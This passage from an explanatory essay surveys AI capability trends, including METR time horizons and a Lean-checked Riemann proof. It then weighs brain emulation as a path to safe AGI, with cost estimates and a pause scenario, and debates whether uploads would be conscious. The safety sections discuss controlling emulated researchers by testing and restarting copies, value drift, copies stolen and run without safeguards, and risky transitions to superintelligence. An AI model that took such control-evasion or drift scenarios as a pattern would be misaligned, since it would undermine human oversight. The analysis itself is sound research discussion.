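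Time horizons this long are hard to measure. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they take people instead of measuring it. The November tests added longer tasks. The direction of the trend is much more certain than any single figure.

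Mathematics gives clearer evidence, because a computer can check a proof line by line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check.

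Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. Two of those programs have themselves been proven unable to accept a false proof.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account in which Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude over months of work on the proof. The account contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof shows how far a person and a model can get together, but OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a model can do with little help.

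AI models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In one of METR's new tests, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

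Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern. It saw progress accelerate on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other work may not have sped up as much. In October 2026 the group reported that models had failed to match a training method that people had recently invented. Inventing such methods is a large part of AI research, so this failure is stronger evidence of a meaningful gap than a low score on a quiz would be.

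### Are these systems general enough?

Critics can fairly say that a machine with such uneven abilities is not an AGI. If AGI requires expert work across most fields, METR's results on judgement count against the current models. The case for calling them AGI is stronger if the standard is only what an ordinary adult can do at a computer, since few adults could complete a programming task that takes a specialist 27 hours. But an ordinary adult also learns on the job, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so it relies on the text in its context window and any notes it has saved.

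An upload with frozen synapses would have much the same limitation, so this is an odd reason to prefer emulation, at least until researchers know the rules by which synapses change. The lack of AGI also does not affect Kurzweil's narrower claim, which was about the Turing test.

A second objection is that the missing abilities require a brain-like design. The best candidate for such an ability is learning from little data. By the early teens a person has heard or read something like 100 million words, while Llama 3.1 trained on about 150,000 times as many tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because children also learn by seeing and doing, and evolution shaped their brains beforehand. But human learning must still use information far more efficiently in some respects. That could matter a lot for work such as choosing a research direction, where each attempt may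 take months to succeed or fail and there are few examples to learn from.

If brains have a better way of learning, engineers could borrow that principle, as they borrowed the artificial neuron, without copying the rest of the brain. Emulation would be necessary only if the advantage came from so many interacting details that nobody could extract it. No experiment has ruled this out. The argument for emulation would be more persuasive if some brain model could already do a task that conventional AI could not, but the best current models of whole brains, those of the fly, mostly reproduce reflexes.

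Objectors must also explain why AI overcame earlier supposed limits. One was that a machine couldn't pass as a person without having lived a human life, yet judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual people. Kapor may still be right about two-hour interviews, but training on text written by people with bodies was enough for short ones.

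### Human writing as an indirect copy

Another objection is that language models did copy human minds, through people's writing. People's beliefs, habits of reasoning and humor leave traces in text, so a network that predicts the text well must capture some of the regularities in the minds that produced it. On this view, a language model is a rough copy of millions of people, and it is misleading to say that engineers built it without copying a brain.

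Much of this is true. A language model's training penalty is lowest when its predictions exactly match the probabilities with which people write each next token. The persona prompt worked because the training text contained plenty of slang written by introverted young people. Without human writing, the models would have had nothing to learn from, so their success does not show that engineers could have reached the same point from first principles.

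However, the network copies only the writers' output, so it simulates human writing rather than emulating the writers. Like the model trained on a diary, it does not preserve any particular person. The objection therefore does not refute Kurzweil's claim that uploading was unnecessary, since he expected machines to gain human knowledge by reading books.

Reinforcement learning weakens the comparison further, because a model that tries thousands of solutions and keeps what works can find methods that no person has written down. The Riemann proof drew on much of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to a mathematician whom Torres cites, but the proof itself was new.

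Much of an expert's judgement is tacit and never written down, as Kapor stressed. If the objection is right about where the models' abilities come from, those abilities may not extend to work that depends on such judgement. The models' weak results on designing evaluations fit this explanation. They fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that software cannot check such work and so cannot be used to train models on it. Existing tests do not distinguish between the two.

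### If progress stopped short

At the pace METR measured, models would in nine or ten months be able to do tasks that take a person a month of full-time work. That pace may not last. If AI stalled before it could do the full range of human intellectual work, the case for emulation as a route to AGI would be stronger, because an emulation's abilities don't need to be written down or checkable by software. A faithful copy of a good research director's brain should have her judgement, even if nobody could explain it.

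The case for emulation would be stronger if AI stalled, but how much stronger would depend on the cause. If AI lacked suitable training material, emulation would be a viable alternative, though there would be cheaper ones, such as recording experts at work or borrowing a learning rule from the brain. A shortage of computing power would hurt emulation more than AI, because a brain model needs far more operations to hold the same conversation. If AI had trouble learning from experience, emulation probably would too, since plasticity is the aspect of the brain that modellers understand least.

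The stall would also have to last a long time, because even Schons's optimistic forecast puts the first human emulation about two decades away. AI researchers would have those decades to find another way past the obstacle.

AI progress shows little sign of stalling so far. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR studied progress at Anthropic in October 2026 and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October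 2026* (2026).

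## The proposal to build emulations first for the sake of safety

AGI does not seem to require brain emulation, but some researchers want to build emulations first because they expect them to be safer. Nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making sure that a highly capable AI will pursue aims people would endorse. An emulation of a decent person would start with that person's values, so programmers would not have to specify them. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford, describes emulations as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

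The organisers named three conditions for the strategy to work: AGI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and that effort must not create other serious risks. Most later debate has been about whether these conditions hold.

### What a trusted copy could do

Anna Salamon gave an early version of the case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She describes a project that would copy people whose character was already known and set the copies to work on making AI safe. The project could test a copy thoroughly, save it in a good state and restart it from that state whenever it began to change. If the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 years of working time to design safety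 measures.

Others hope to go further and improve an emulation step by step until it is superintelligent, checking its values at each stage. A more modest proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values and use the results to align other AI.

Salamon does not regard a world of emulations as a stable end point. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so the benefit of emulations would be better preparation for AGI. Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he examines three supposed advantages of emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book, gives his doubts about each.

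| Supposed advantage | Bostrom's doubts |
|---|---|
| We know how human minds perform | We know much less about modified ones, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand |
| Emulations inherit human values | A copy good enough to do useful work may be too crude to keep them, and people are often not very nice |
| The transition to superintelligence would be slower | It might not be, and a slow transition makes it more likely that several powers end up competing |

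Bostrom concludes that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that a second transition, from emulations to AI, might follow. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carried a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If the move to emulations carried a 10 percent risk and the later move to AI 20 percent, the combined risk would be 28 percent, only slightly lower. Building emulations first is worthwhile only if emulated researchers make the second transition much safer than people could.

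### An economy of copied workers

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the fullest account of a world with emulations. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to emulate brains within the next century or so, before anyone builds another kind of human-level AI, and then applies standard economics to that world.

Most of his forecast follows from emulations being cheap to copy. A company that employs an excellent emulated engineer could make another for the price of the hardware needed to run the copy. It would keep doing so as long as each copy earned more than the hardware cost, so competition would push wages down towards that cost. Most emulations would therefore be copies of a small number of very productive people, working long hours for little more than their upkeep. A typical one would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and many would exist only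 for a single task. The economy might double every month. The whole era could last only a year or two, but to its inhabitants it would feel like one or two thousand years.

Biological people retire and live on their investments. The emulations never go hungry or get sick, and they spend their free time in pleasant virtual surroundings. The economist Bryan Caplan called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim", and argued that employers would copy the most docile people rather than the most impressive. Hanson rejected both criticisms.

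In Hanson's scenario, emulations that copied themselves readily and accepted any working conditions would soon outnumber the rest. This is a problem for the safety case even if the first volunteers have excellent values. Maria Avramidou of Oxford University discussed this kind of natural selection among emulations at Foresight's 2024 workshop in Berkeley (Rao, 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). She thinks that people could shape the environment in which emulations compete so that cooperating with humans gives them an advantage. That seems possible, but regulators would have to oversee an economy that changed a thousand times faster than they could think.

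In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower, making its effects more gradual. They also argue that emulations are more likely to destabilise international politics if attackers can easily steal computing time. Poor computer security would also threaten a plan that relied on trusted copies, since a thief could run a stolen copy without any of the safeguards.

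Hanson's assumption that emulations would come first now looks unlikely to hold, because AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work and no emulation does any.

### Brain-inspired AI might come first

Research on emulation could speed up the AI that its supporters fear. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that engineers would produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before they could copy a person faithfully. He expected their work to spill over even earlier into neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular one. Eth's *The technological landscape affecting artificial general intelligence* explains that Bostrom considers this the least safe of the main routes to AGI. Such an AI would be messier than one designed from scratch, and it would lack the safeguards, such as empathy, that come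 with a complete human brain.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the objection in the most detail. It accepts that a faithful human emulation would be well worth its risks, but argues that researchers will learn to reproduce some of the brain's parts and processes long before they can reproduce them all. AI companies have the money and skill to exploit each partial success. On this argument, emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, and most projects would stop short of that.

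One response is to work in secret, but the essay argues that a project large enough to emulate a person would probably leak. Another is to copy the brain blindly, as Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap proposed, without discovering principles that others could use. However, a laboratory that could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, which AI developers might then train for their own purposes. A third is to build only a frozen copy, which cannot learn, but the essay predicts that it would be about as useful as existing language models.

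Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with much of this but defends mapping the brain's wiring. In a discussion below *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he argues that the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns. Since the cortex seems to use much the same method throughout, small studies can already investigate it, and a complete map would add little. The circuits behind innate drives such as loneliness and compassion, by contrast, consist of thousands of distinct groups of neurons. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, and a map would show which are worth studying. Byrnes wants to use the findings about these circuits to give AI better motives, which wouldn't require emulating anyone.

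Eth's answer is to choose tools that help emulation more than they help brain-inspired AI. He suggests nanoscale probes that record from neurons.

The history of AI is somewhat reassuring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo by LessWrong user djbinder (2026), estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, assuming that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of AI progress. The essay replies that neuroscience has contributed little so far because brain emulation has made so little progress, and that a successful project would have much more to offer. This is fair, since past experience cannot measure the value of a discovery that nobody has made. The leak would matter most if AI stalled because it lacked a better way to learn from few examples. Emulation would also be most attractive in that case, so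 it would be hard to get the benefit without the danger.

### Whether the copy would stay trustworthy

People who behave well in ordinary life might behave differently if they ran at five times normal speed, could copy themselves and held great power. Nobody has been in that position, so a person's record before scanning is limited evidence of how their emulation would behave. djbinder also questions whether people are more trustworthy than AI systems. Developers test language models extensively and can inspect their internal states far more closely than anyone can inspect a living person's.

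An imperfect emulation poses another danger. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories. Variation in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for synaptic change might therefore keep the original person's memories but have different moods and judgement, like someone on a long course of drugs. djbinder thinks it quite possible that such an emulation would be "effectively drunk or insane". Making an emulation more intelligent would change its brain far more than any of these drugs.

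Engineers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain, training parts of the emulation until the whole works. According to the essay, this finds useful components, which may differ from those in a human brain. A mind built this way might be convincingly human for half a minute and then drift away from human behavior as its non-human parts learned.

Salamon's answer to such worries is to test copies and restart them. Restarting a copy every day would stop it from drifting, but would also erase what it had learned, which it would need for research lasting months. Letting it run for months would require tests of how it changed over that time. Developers can also copy, test and restart an ordinary AI system. An emulation's distinctive advantage is that its values came from a person, and this depends on how faithfully it reproduces that person.

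The more modest proposal is to study an emulation's values. djbinder thinks there are easier ways to learn about human values. Researchers can interview living people, and language models trained on human writing already contain detailed information about what people value. But a system can predict what a kind person would do without being disposed to act that way. An emulation might help explain that difference, if it were built in time.

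### Copies that could suffer

The more faithful an emulation is, the harder it is to justify treating it as a tool. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg worries that emulations might have rights but lead lives not worth living, or be unable to express what they want. It is also unclear when an operator may switch an emulation off, or whether it has a right to run at normal speed.

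*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal may have the same experiences as the original and treat it accordingly. According to Foresight Institute, the philosopher Robert Long described human emulations at the 2023 workshop as an easy case among digital minds because they resemble us so closely.

This objection applies to Salamon's plan, which depends on repeatedly testing a copy and discarding the versions that go wrong. She concedes that moral objections might prevent it. Volunteers could consent before the scan, and a project could give copies comfortable surroundings and let them stop participating. These measures would reduce the harm, but a copy free to refuse would be less useful for controlled testing. The measures also could not protect early copies that suffered because of errors in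 the emulation.

### The price of an hour's work

Jacob Cannell told the 2023 workshop that emulation must cost no more than AGI if it is to be economically viable. djbinder's memo attempts the comparison, using estimates made with the help of the AI model Claude. The cost of one hour of human work from an emulation is

processors × price per processor-hour ÷ speed

where a speed of 1 means that the emulation thinks as fast as a living person. With 20,000 processors at $2 an hour each, an hour of running time costs $40,000. If the emulation runs at between one and five times human speed, an hour of its work costs between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, or 40 to 200 times less.

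The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model is Zanichelli and colleagues' five-compartment one, with lasting synaptic change added.
- The program uses event-driven methods, and engineers have deleted some of the weakest synapses.
- The processors are Nvidia H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and the emulation needs so many because of the memory its synapses take up.
- The processors must all exchange messages after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, which limits the speed to about five times a living brain's.

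djbinder gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 processors. The limit on speed is as damaging to the original safety case as the price. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give emulated researchers 20 years of working time rather than 4,000.

There also could not be many emulations, since djbinder estimates that 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run only about 20. At top speed, those 20 would do the work of 100 people and cost about $7 billion a year. A safety project could hire 100 living researchers for far less, so the emulations would be worth the money only if the people they copied were irreplaceable. Hanson's economy could not begin at these prices either, because no employer would pay $8,000 for an hour of work that a living person would do for $200.

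### Which inputs would have to change

Halving the number of processors would help less than it seems to, because each processor would have twice as many neurons to compute and the emulation could no longer run at five times human speed. djbinder calculates that computing the neurons' equations alone would require about 2,300 processors at human speed, even if the synapses took no memory. An hour of work would therefore cost at least about $4,600, still 23 times the professional's rate.

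Simulating simple point neurons would take about a hundredth of that computation, but storing the synapses would still fill the memory of about 20,000 processors. djbinder thinks that at 100 times human speed, messages between processors would leave no time for calculation. Even at that speed, an hour of work would cost $400.

Cheaper hardware alone could change the result, but the price of a processor-hour would have to fall from $2 to between 1 and 5 cents. At Kurzweil's estimate of how fast computing has become cheaper since 2005, that would take roughly seven to eleven years, although the price of memory, which matters most here, may fall more slowly. By the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation, an emulation might well cost less than a living professional. The cost comparison with human workers is therefore a much weaker argument against emulations built decades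 from now than against ones built soon.

Cheaper hardware would not make emulations competitive with AI, because AI runs on the same hardware. The 20,000 processors that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, or about 200 copies if future models need 100 processors each. To match those numbers, an emulation would have to run on 200 to 2,500 times fewer processors. djbinder also finds that an emulation would cost about a million times as much as AI to write a 2,000-word document. This comparison favors AI because it leaves out any reasoning the model does before writing. But even if that reasoning made AI a hundred times more expensive, the emulation would still cost about 10,000 times as much.

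All this assumes that AI can do the work. If a task needed judgement that only people had, the price of AI would be irrelevant, and the emulation would compete with a living expert.

### Compressed emulations

Compression could change the cost comparison more than anything else. Engineers would run a full emulation, record what it did and train a smaller neural network to do the same. djbinder cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough for the brain's cognitive work. At the memo's processing speeds, that would take about eight H100s and cost $16 an hour. A compressed emulation would then cost far less than a living professional and about as much to run as a current AI model.

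However, Carlsmith only estimated how much computation might suffice, and nobody knows how to find a program that runs on that amount. The task would be easiest if the brain divided neatly into regions, so that engineers could record and imitate the spikes of one region at a time. If they could learn only from the emulation's behaviour, they would need much more data. djbinder expects a compressed emulation to reproduce the next few seconds of a person's responses but doubts that it would capture how the person's beliefs develop over years.

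Running the teacher for one subjective year would cost about $70 million to $350 million, much less than the billions needed for the scan. At five times human speed, that year would take about ten weeks. But training might require many such years, and the teacher might be a conscious person who had to live through them.

Participants in the 2024 workshop discussed a shortcut they called low-fidelity emulation. Rao describes Catalin Mitelut's plan to record rodents' neural activity and behaviour and train a model to predict both, much as a language model predicts text. Building such a model might not require a complete wiring diagram.

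A compressed or low-fidelity copy would be a simulation rather than an emulation. The case for trusting an emulation is that it behaves well for the same reasons as the person it copies. A compressed copy might behave like the person in every test but differently in a situation its training did not cover. Its developers would have to show that it was trustworthy, as they would for any other AI, and emulation was supposed to avoid that problem.

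### Arriving about a year after AGI

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so it would most likely arrive before human emulation. Superintelligent AI could then trace neurons and design experiments almost at once, but it could not make tissue grow or chemicals soak into a brain much faster. The memo gives a schedule for the work that would remain:

| Step | Time |
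|---|---|
| Growing neurons and working out how they respond and learn | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and testing at least one mouse | 2–4 months |
| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

The steps have to happen largely in sequence. djbinder gives about six months as a very optimistic total and thinks the work could easily take more than a year. The estimate assumes that superintelligence finds no fundamentally faster way to scan a brain, which is hard to judge in advance. But even with faster scanning, testing whether a copy stays sane for a subjective year would take ten weeks per trial at five times human speed. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey first.

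A year could be decisive if AI kept improving. By the time the first emulated researchers were ready to help with alignment, AI systems might be far more capable, and people might already have made the main decisions about them.

### Pausing AI so that emulation can catch up

If governments paused the development of more capable AI, emulations could come first. They would not have to compete with such AI on price, and they might find a way to end the pause safely. djbinder regards this as the most favourable case for investing in emulation.

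The necessary length of the pause depends on when it starts. If it started before AGI, emulation researchers would have no superintelligent help, and the pause would have to last until the late 2040s on Schons's optimistic forecast, or until about 2125 on the median forecast of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024. A pause that started just after AGI might need to last only a year or two, but governments would have to let very capable AI systems work on emulation while preventing anyone from using them to build better AI.

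Supporters of delay also disagree about how to use the time. The essay against emulation research supports using treaties and social pressure to postpone AGI for as long as possible, but it favors research on making living people more intelligent over work on emulation. Bostrom, too, has called biological enhancement perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence.

djbinder tries to calculate what money spent on emulation now would achieve if there were a pause after AGI. Suppose that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that emulation takes T months, and that earlier spending brings it forward by Δ months. The spending matters only if the pause would have collapsed during those last Δ months, which has a probability of about

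h × Δ × e^(−hT)

djbinder estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months out of 12. The probability is highest when h is 1/12, and even then it is only 0.9 percent. Allowing for less convenient timing, djbinder uses 0.3 percent. The memo then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety, a 10 percent chance that a pause would be politically possible in that case, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrived in time. Multiplying these together gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million.

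The two 10 percent figures are guesses, and raising both to 50 percent would make the benefit 25 times larger. The calculation also covers only the value of developing emulation sooner. If a pause lasted for decades, emulation could arrive without the extra $100 million, so a low return on that money would not mean that emulations were of little use.

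## Would an uploaded mind be conscious?

A being is conscious, in the sense meant here, if it has any experiences at all, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. This is true of a person and presumably not of a stone. Suppose a team uploaded Ruth, and the upload recognised her daughter, made her usual jokes and described how much it enjoyed a piece of music. The team still wouldn't know whether it enjoyed anything, because the same internal steps would have produced its words whether or not any feeling came with them.

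More measurements would not settle the matter. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter", and that a complete physical description of a mouse doesn't seem to tell us what it is like to be one. Experts also disagree widely about machine consciousness. According to *AI and Consciousness*, Chalmers estimated in 2023 that the chance of conscious AI within a decade was about 25 percent, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious.

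An emulation could do the work of an AGI without being conscious. But anyone hoping to live on as an upload would gain little if the upload felt nothing, and the worry about making copies suffer applies only if they can feel.

### The functionalist argument

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for instance, is whatever injury causes and whatever in turn makes a person wince, complain and want it to stop. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, separates this from computational functionalism, the further claim that the organisation that matters is a computation, so that running the right program is enough. The argument for conscious uploads is short:

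1. A system's experiences depend only on how its parts are causally organised.
2. A good enough emulation has the same causal organisation as the brain it copies.
3. The emulation therefore has the same experiences.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives a careful version of the first premise. A description of a system's organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. It must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, which for a brain probably means going down to neurons. Two systems share an organisation if their parts match one for one and follow the same rules. This criterion is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition of emulation. Chalmers proposes, as a law of nature, that systems with the same organisation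 have the same experiences, so someone could accept his proposal and still think that experience is something over and above the physical process.

Critics find the premise absurd in some cases. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China doing the work of a brain's neurons, and found it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a mass of neurons to produce experience, yet it does. He uses a thought experiment to try to settle the disagreement.

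### Swapping neurons for chips

Chalmers imagines himself at a noisy basketball game while someone replaces his neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces. In the end no neurons remain, and he calls the resulting system Robot.

His first argument concerns fading qualia. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) It begins by assuming what he wants to refute:

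1. Robot has the same organisation as the original person but no experience.
2. A series of tiny replacements connects the person to Robot, and the organisation stays the same throughout.
3. Experience must therefore vanish somewhere along the series, either suddenly or gradually.
4. It can't plausibly vanish suddenly. Swapping one neuron would then switch off a whole field of vivid experience, a jump unlike any in the known laws of nature.
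5. It can't plausibly fade gradually. Someone halfway along would then be rational and conscious but wrong about nearly everything he was feeling.
6. The assumption is therefore probably false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers gives the name Joe to the person halfway along. Joe's brain is still organised the same way, so he admires the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the din, but he experiences only pale pink and murky brown and barely hears the noise.

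The philosopher John Searle instead imagined that such a patient would realise he was going blind and want to cry out, but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could contain this panic, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle doesn't attribute the panic to the chips.

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from the original person's. The dancing qualia argument addresses this possibility:

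1. Assume that a person and a silicon counterpart with the same organisation look at an apple, and that one experiences red and the other blue.
2. Divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so at least one stage makes a noticeable difference.
3. Take a person at the start of that stage. Install the silicon version of the next circuit in the person's head as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits.
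4. Flipping the switch repeatedly makes the person's experience of the apple change back and forth.
5. The organisation stays the same, so the person notices nothing, even while paying full attention.
6. This is very hard to believe, so the assumption is probably false.

Chalmers adds that someone could in principle carry out this experiment on him, and that he would report a steady red. He thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the unchanged organisation guarantees that report whether or not his experience changes, so the experiment could not show whether it had changed. It would mainly serve to persuade people. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers predicts that most people will accept that uploads are conscious once they have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally.

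### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel believe that consciousness can exist in materials very unlike ours, but they reject the neuron-replacement argument. They side with Block, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who have argued that no chip could do everything a neuron does. A neuron's timing depends on the lengths of its fibres. Its membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide drifts through membranes and acts inside neighbouring cells, and blood flow and non-neural cells matter too. Some changes build up inside a neuron long before they affect its spikes. A device that reproduced all this would probably have to be another living neuron.

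Chalmers answers that his principle concerns only systems that share an organisation, so it doesn't depend on whether silicon can have the same organisation as a brain. But if no computer can, we can't use the principle to judge whether an upload would be conscious.

An emulation has to do less than a replacement chip, though. The chip has to absorb and release real nitric oxide among living cells, whereas the emulation only has to compute how the gas would spread and what it would do. Emulating a whole brain might therefore be possible even if replacing it piece by piece is not. In that case there would be no actual series of patients like Joe, and the argument would have to rely on other systems in which gradual replacement does work. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if his principle held only for those systems.

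No real emulation will match its brain exactly. To address this, Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, suppose that we can measure how far the emulation's organisation is from the brain's. If the distance is less than ε, their experiences differ by less than L × ε, where L is a constant. But the paper has to assume that L exists, which means assuming that a small error in the emulation never causes a large change in experience.

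### Could Joe be wrong about what he feels?

People can be badly mistaken about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers rejects them as a counterexample because their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works normally. Block objects that Joe's introspection has plainly failed, and that calling him healthy just because his organisation is unchanged begs the question. Pober and Schwitzgebel also think it is reasonable to distrust people's reports midway through such a procedure. Anyone who starts out doubting Robot's reports has little reason to trust Joe's, which come from the same organisation.

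In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) avoids the choice between sudden and gradual loss. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a living brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, bit by bit. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether a bronze statue is still there, but it never becomes a statue of somebody else. Similarly, Joe never has faded experiences, but at some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether he still has the original vivid ones.

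This answer has two controversial implications. One is that a being can be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find unintelligible. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single cells to people in small steps, so a sharp boundary would be surprising. The other is that experience must depend on the whole pattern at once. If each part of the brain produced its own part of experience, and the surgeons replaced all the neurons for vision first, Joe would be blind but would hear normally and insist that he could see. This is the kind of bizarre error Chalmers described, and Mogensen has to deny that it would happen.

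He shows that someone who already thinks consciousness is biological can answer the argument without contradiction, but he doesn't offer evidence that it is biological. He calls the fading qualia argument perhaps the best one on the other side, and notes that Chalmers once thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger but now thinks the reverse.

### From chips to software

Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it directly covers only a brain made of separate chips, each physically connected to its neighbours. An upload would more likely be a program on an ordinary computer, where a few processors take turns updating billions of numbers in memory.

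Chalmers extends the argument in stages. He first imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, each following one neuron's rules. Some of them then take over the work of others, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work with a huge stack of notes. A processor and its memory work in much the same way. Chalmers concludes that the system would be conscious if the notes still had the brain's causal organisation, and that the experiences would belong to the system as a whole rather than to the lone worker.

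Do the notes still have it? Kanai and Ma propose to find out by intervening in a system, and illustrate the method with a very small one. It has two internal values, x and y, and an input u, all of which are 0 or 1. It displays x. At each step

new x = y,  new y = x ⊕ u

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. If x and y start at 0 and the inputs are a single 1 followed by zeros, the display shows 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

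Three different machines could produce this display. The first has one memory cell for x and one for y and overwrites both at every step. The second is a long chain of components, with a new set for each step. The third looks up each answer in a table. Nobody could tell which machine was running by looking only at the display. But if an engineer holds the first machine's y cell at 0 from the start, the display stays at 0. She would have to hold a separate component at every step to get the same effect in the chain, and the table has no y to hold. If consciousness depends on this internal organisation, a giant table of Ruth's responses would not have her experiences, even if its replies were convincing.

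An emulation looks more like the first machine. Each simulated neuron has a value in memory, and changing that value changes what the other simulated neurons do next. Kanai and Ma leave open whether this is enough on an ordinary computer. They prove that if consciousness depends on internal organisation, a system with the same internal organisation as a conscious brain would also be conscious. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost directly from their definitions. It is useful because it requires sceptics to identify something relevant that the emulation lacks, instead of just calling it a simulation.

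### Searle and the simulated storm

Searle's best-known objection is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. His replies are good enough to convince a native speaker, but he understands none of the Chinese. Running a program also means following rules for symbols, so Searle concluded that no program could produce understanding merely by running. In his view, a computer simulating a brain would not become conscious, just as one simulating a storm does not get wet. He held that brains produce minds through their physical powers, which a description of the brain doesn't have.

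Chalmers agrees that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. A good simulation keeps the properties that depend only on a system's organisation and loses those that depend on what the system is made of. The storm comparison therefore assumes that experience depends on material, as wetness does, which is the point in dispute. Kanai and Ma add that the man with the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room may lack the internal organisation of someone who understands Chinese. If the room as a whole had that organisation, Searle would need to say what else was missing.

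These replies show that the storm comparison doesn't refute functionalism, but functionalists still need something like the replacement argument to show that experience is more like computing than like wetness. In his 1980 paper on the Chinese room, Searle allowed that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He never claimed that only neurons could have those powers.

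### Integrated information theory and ordinary computers

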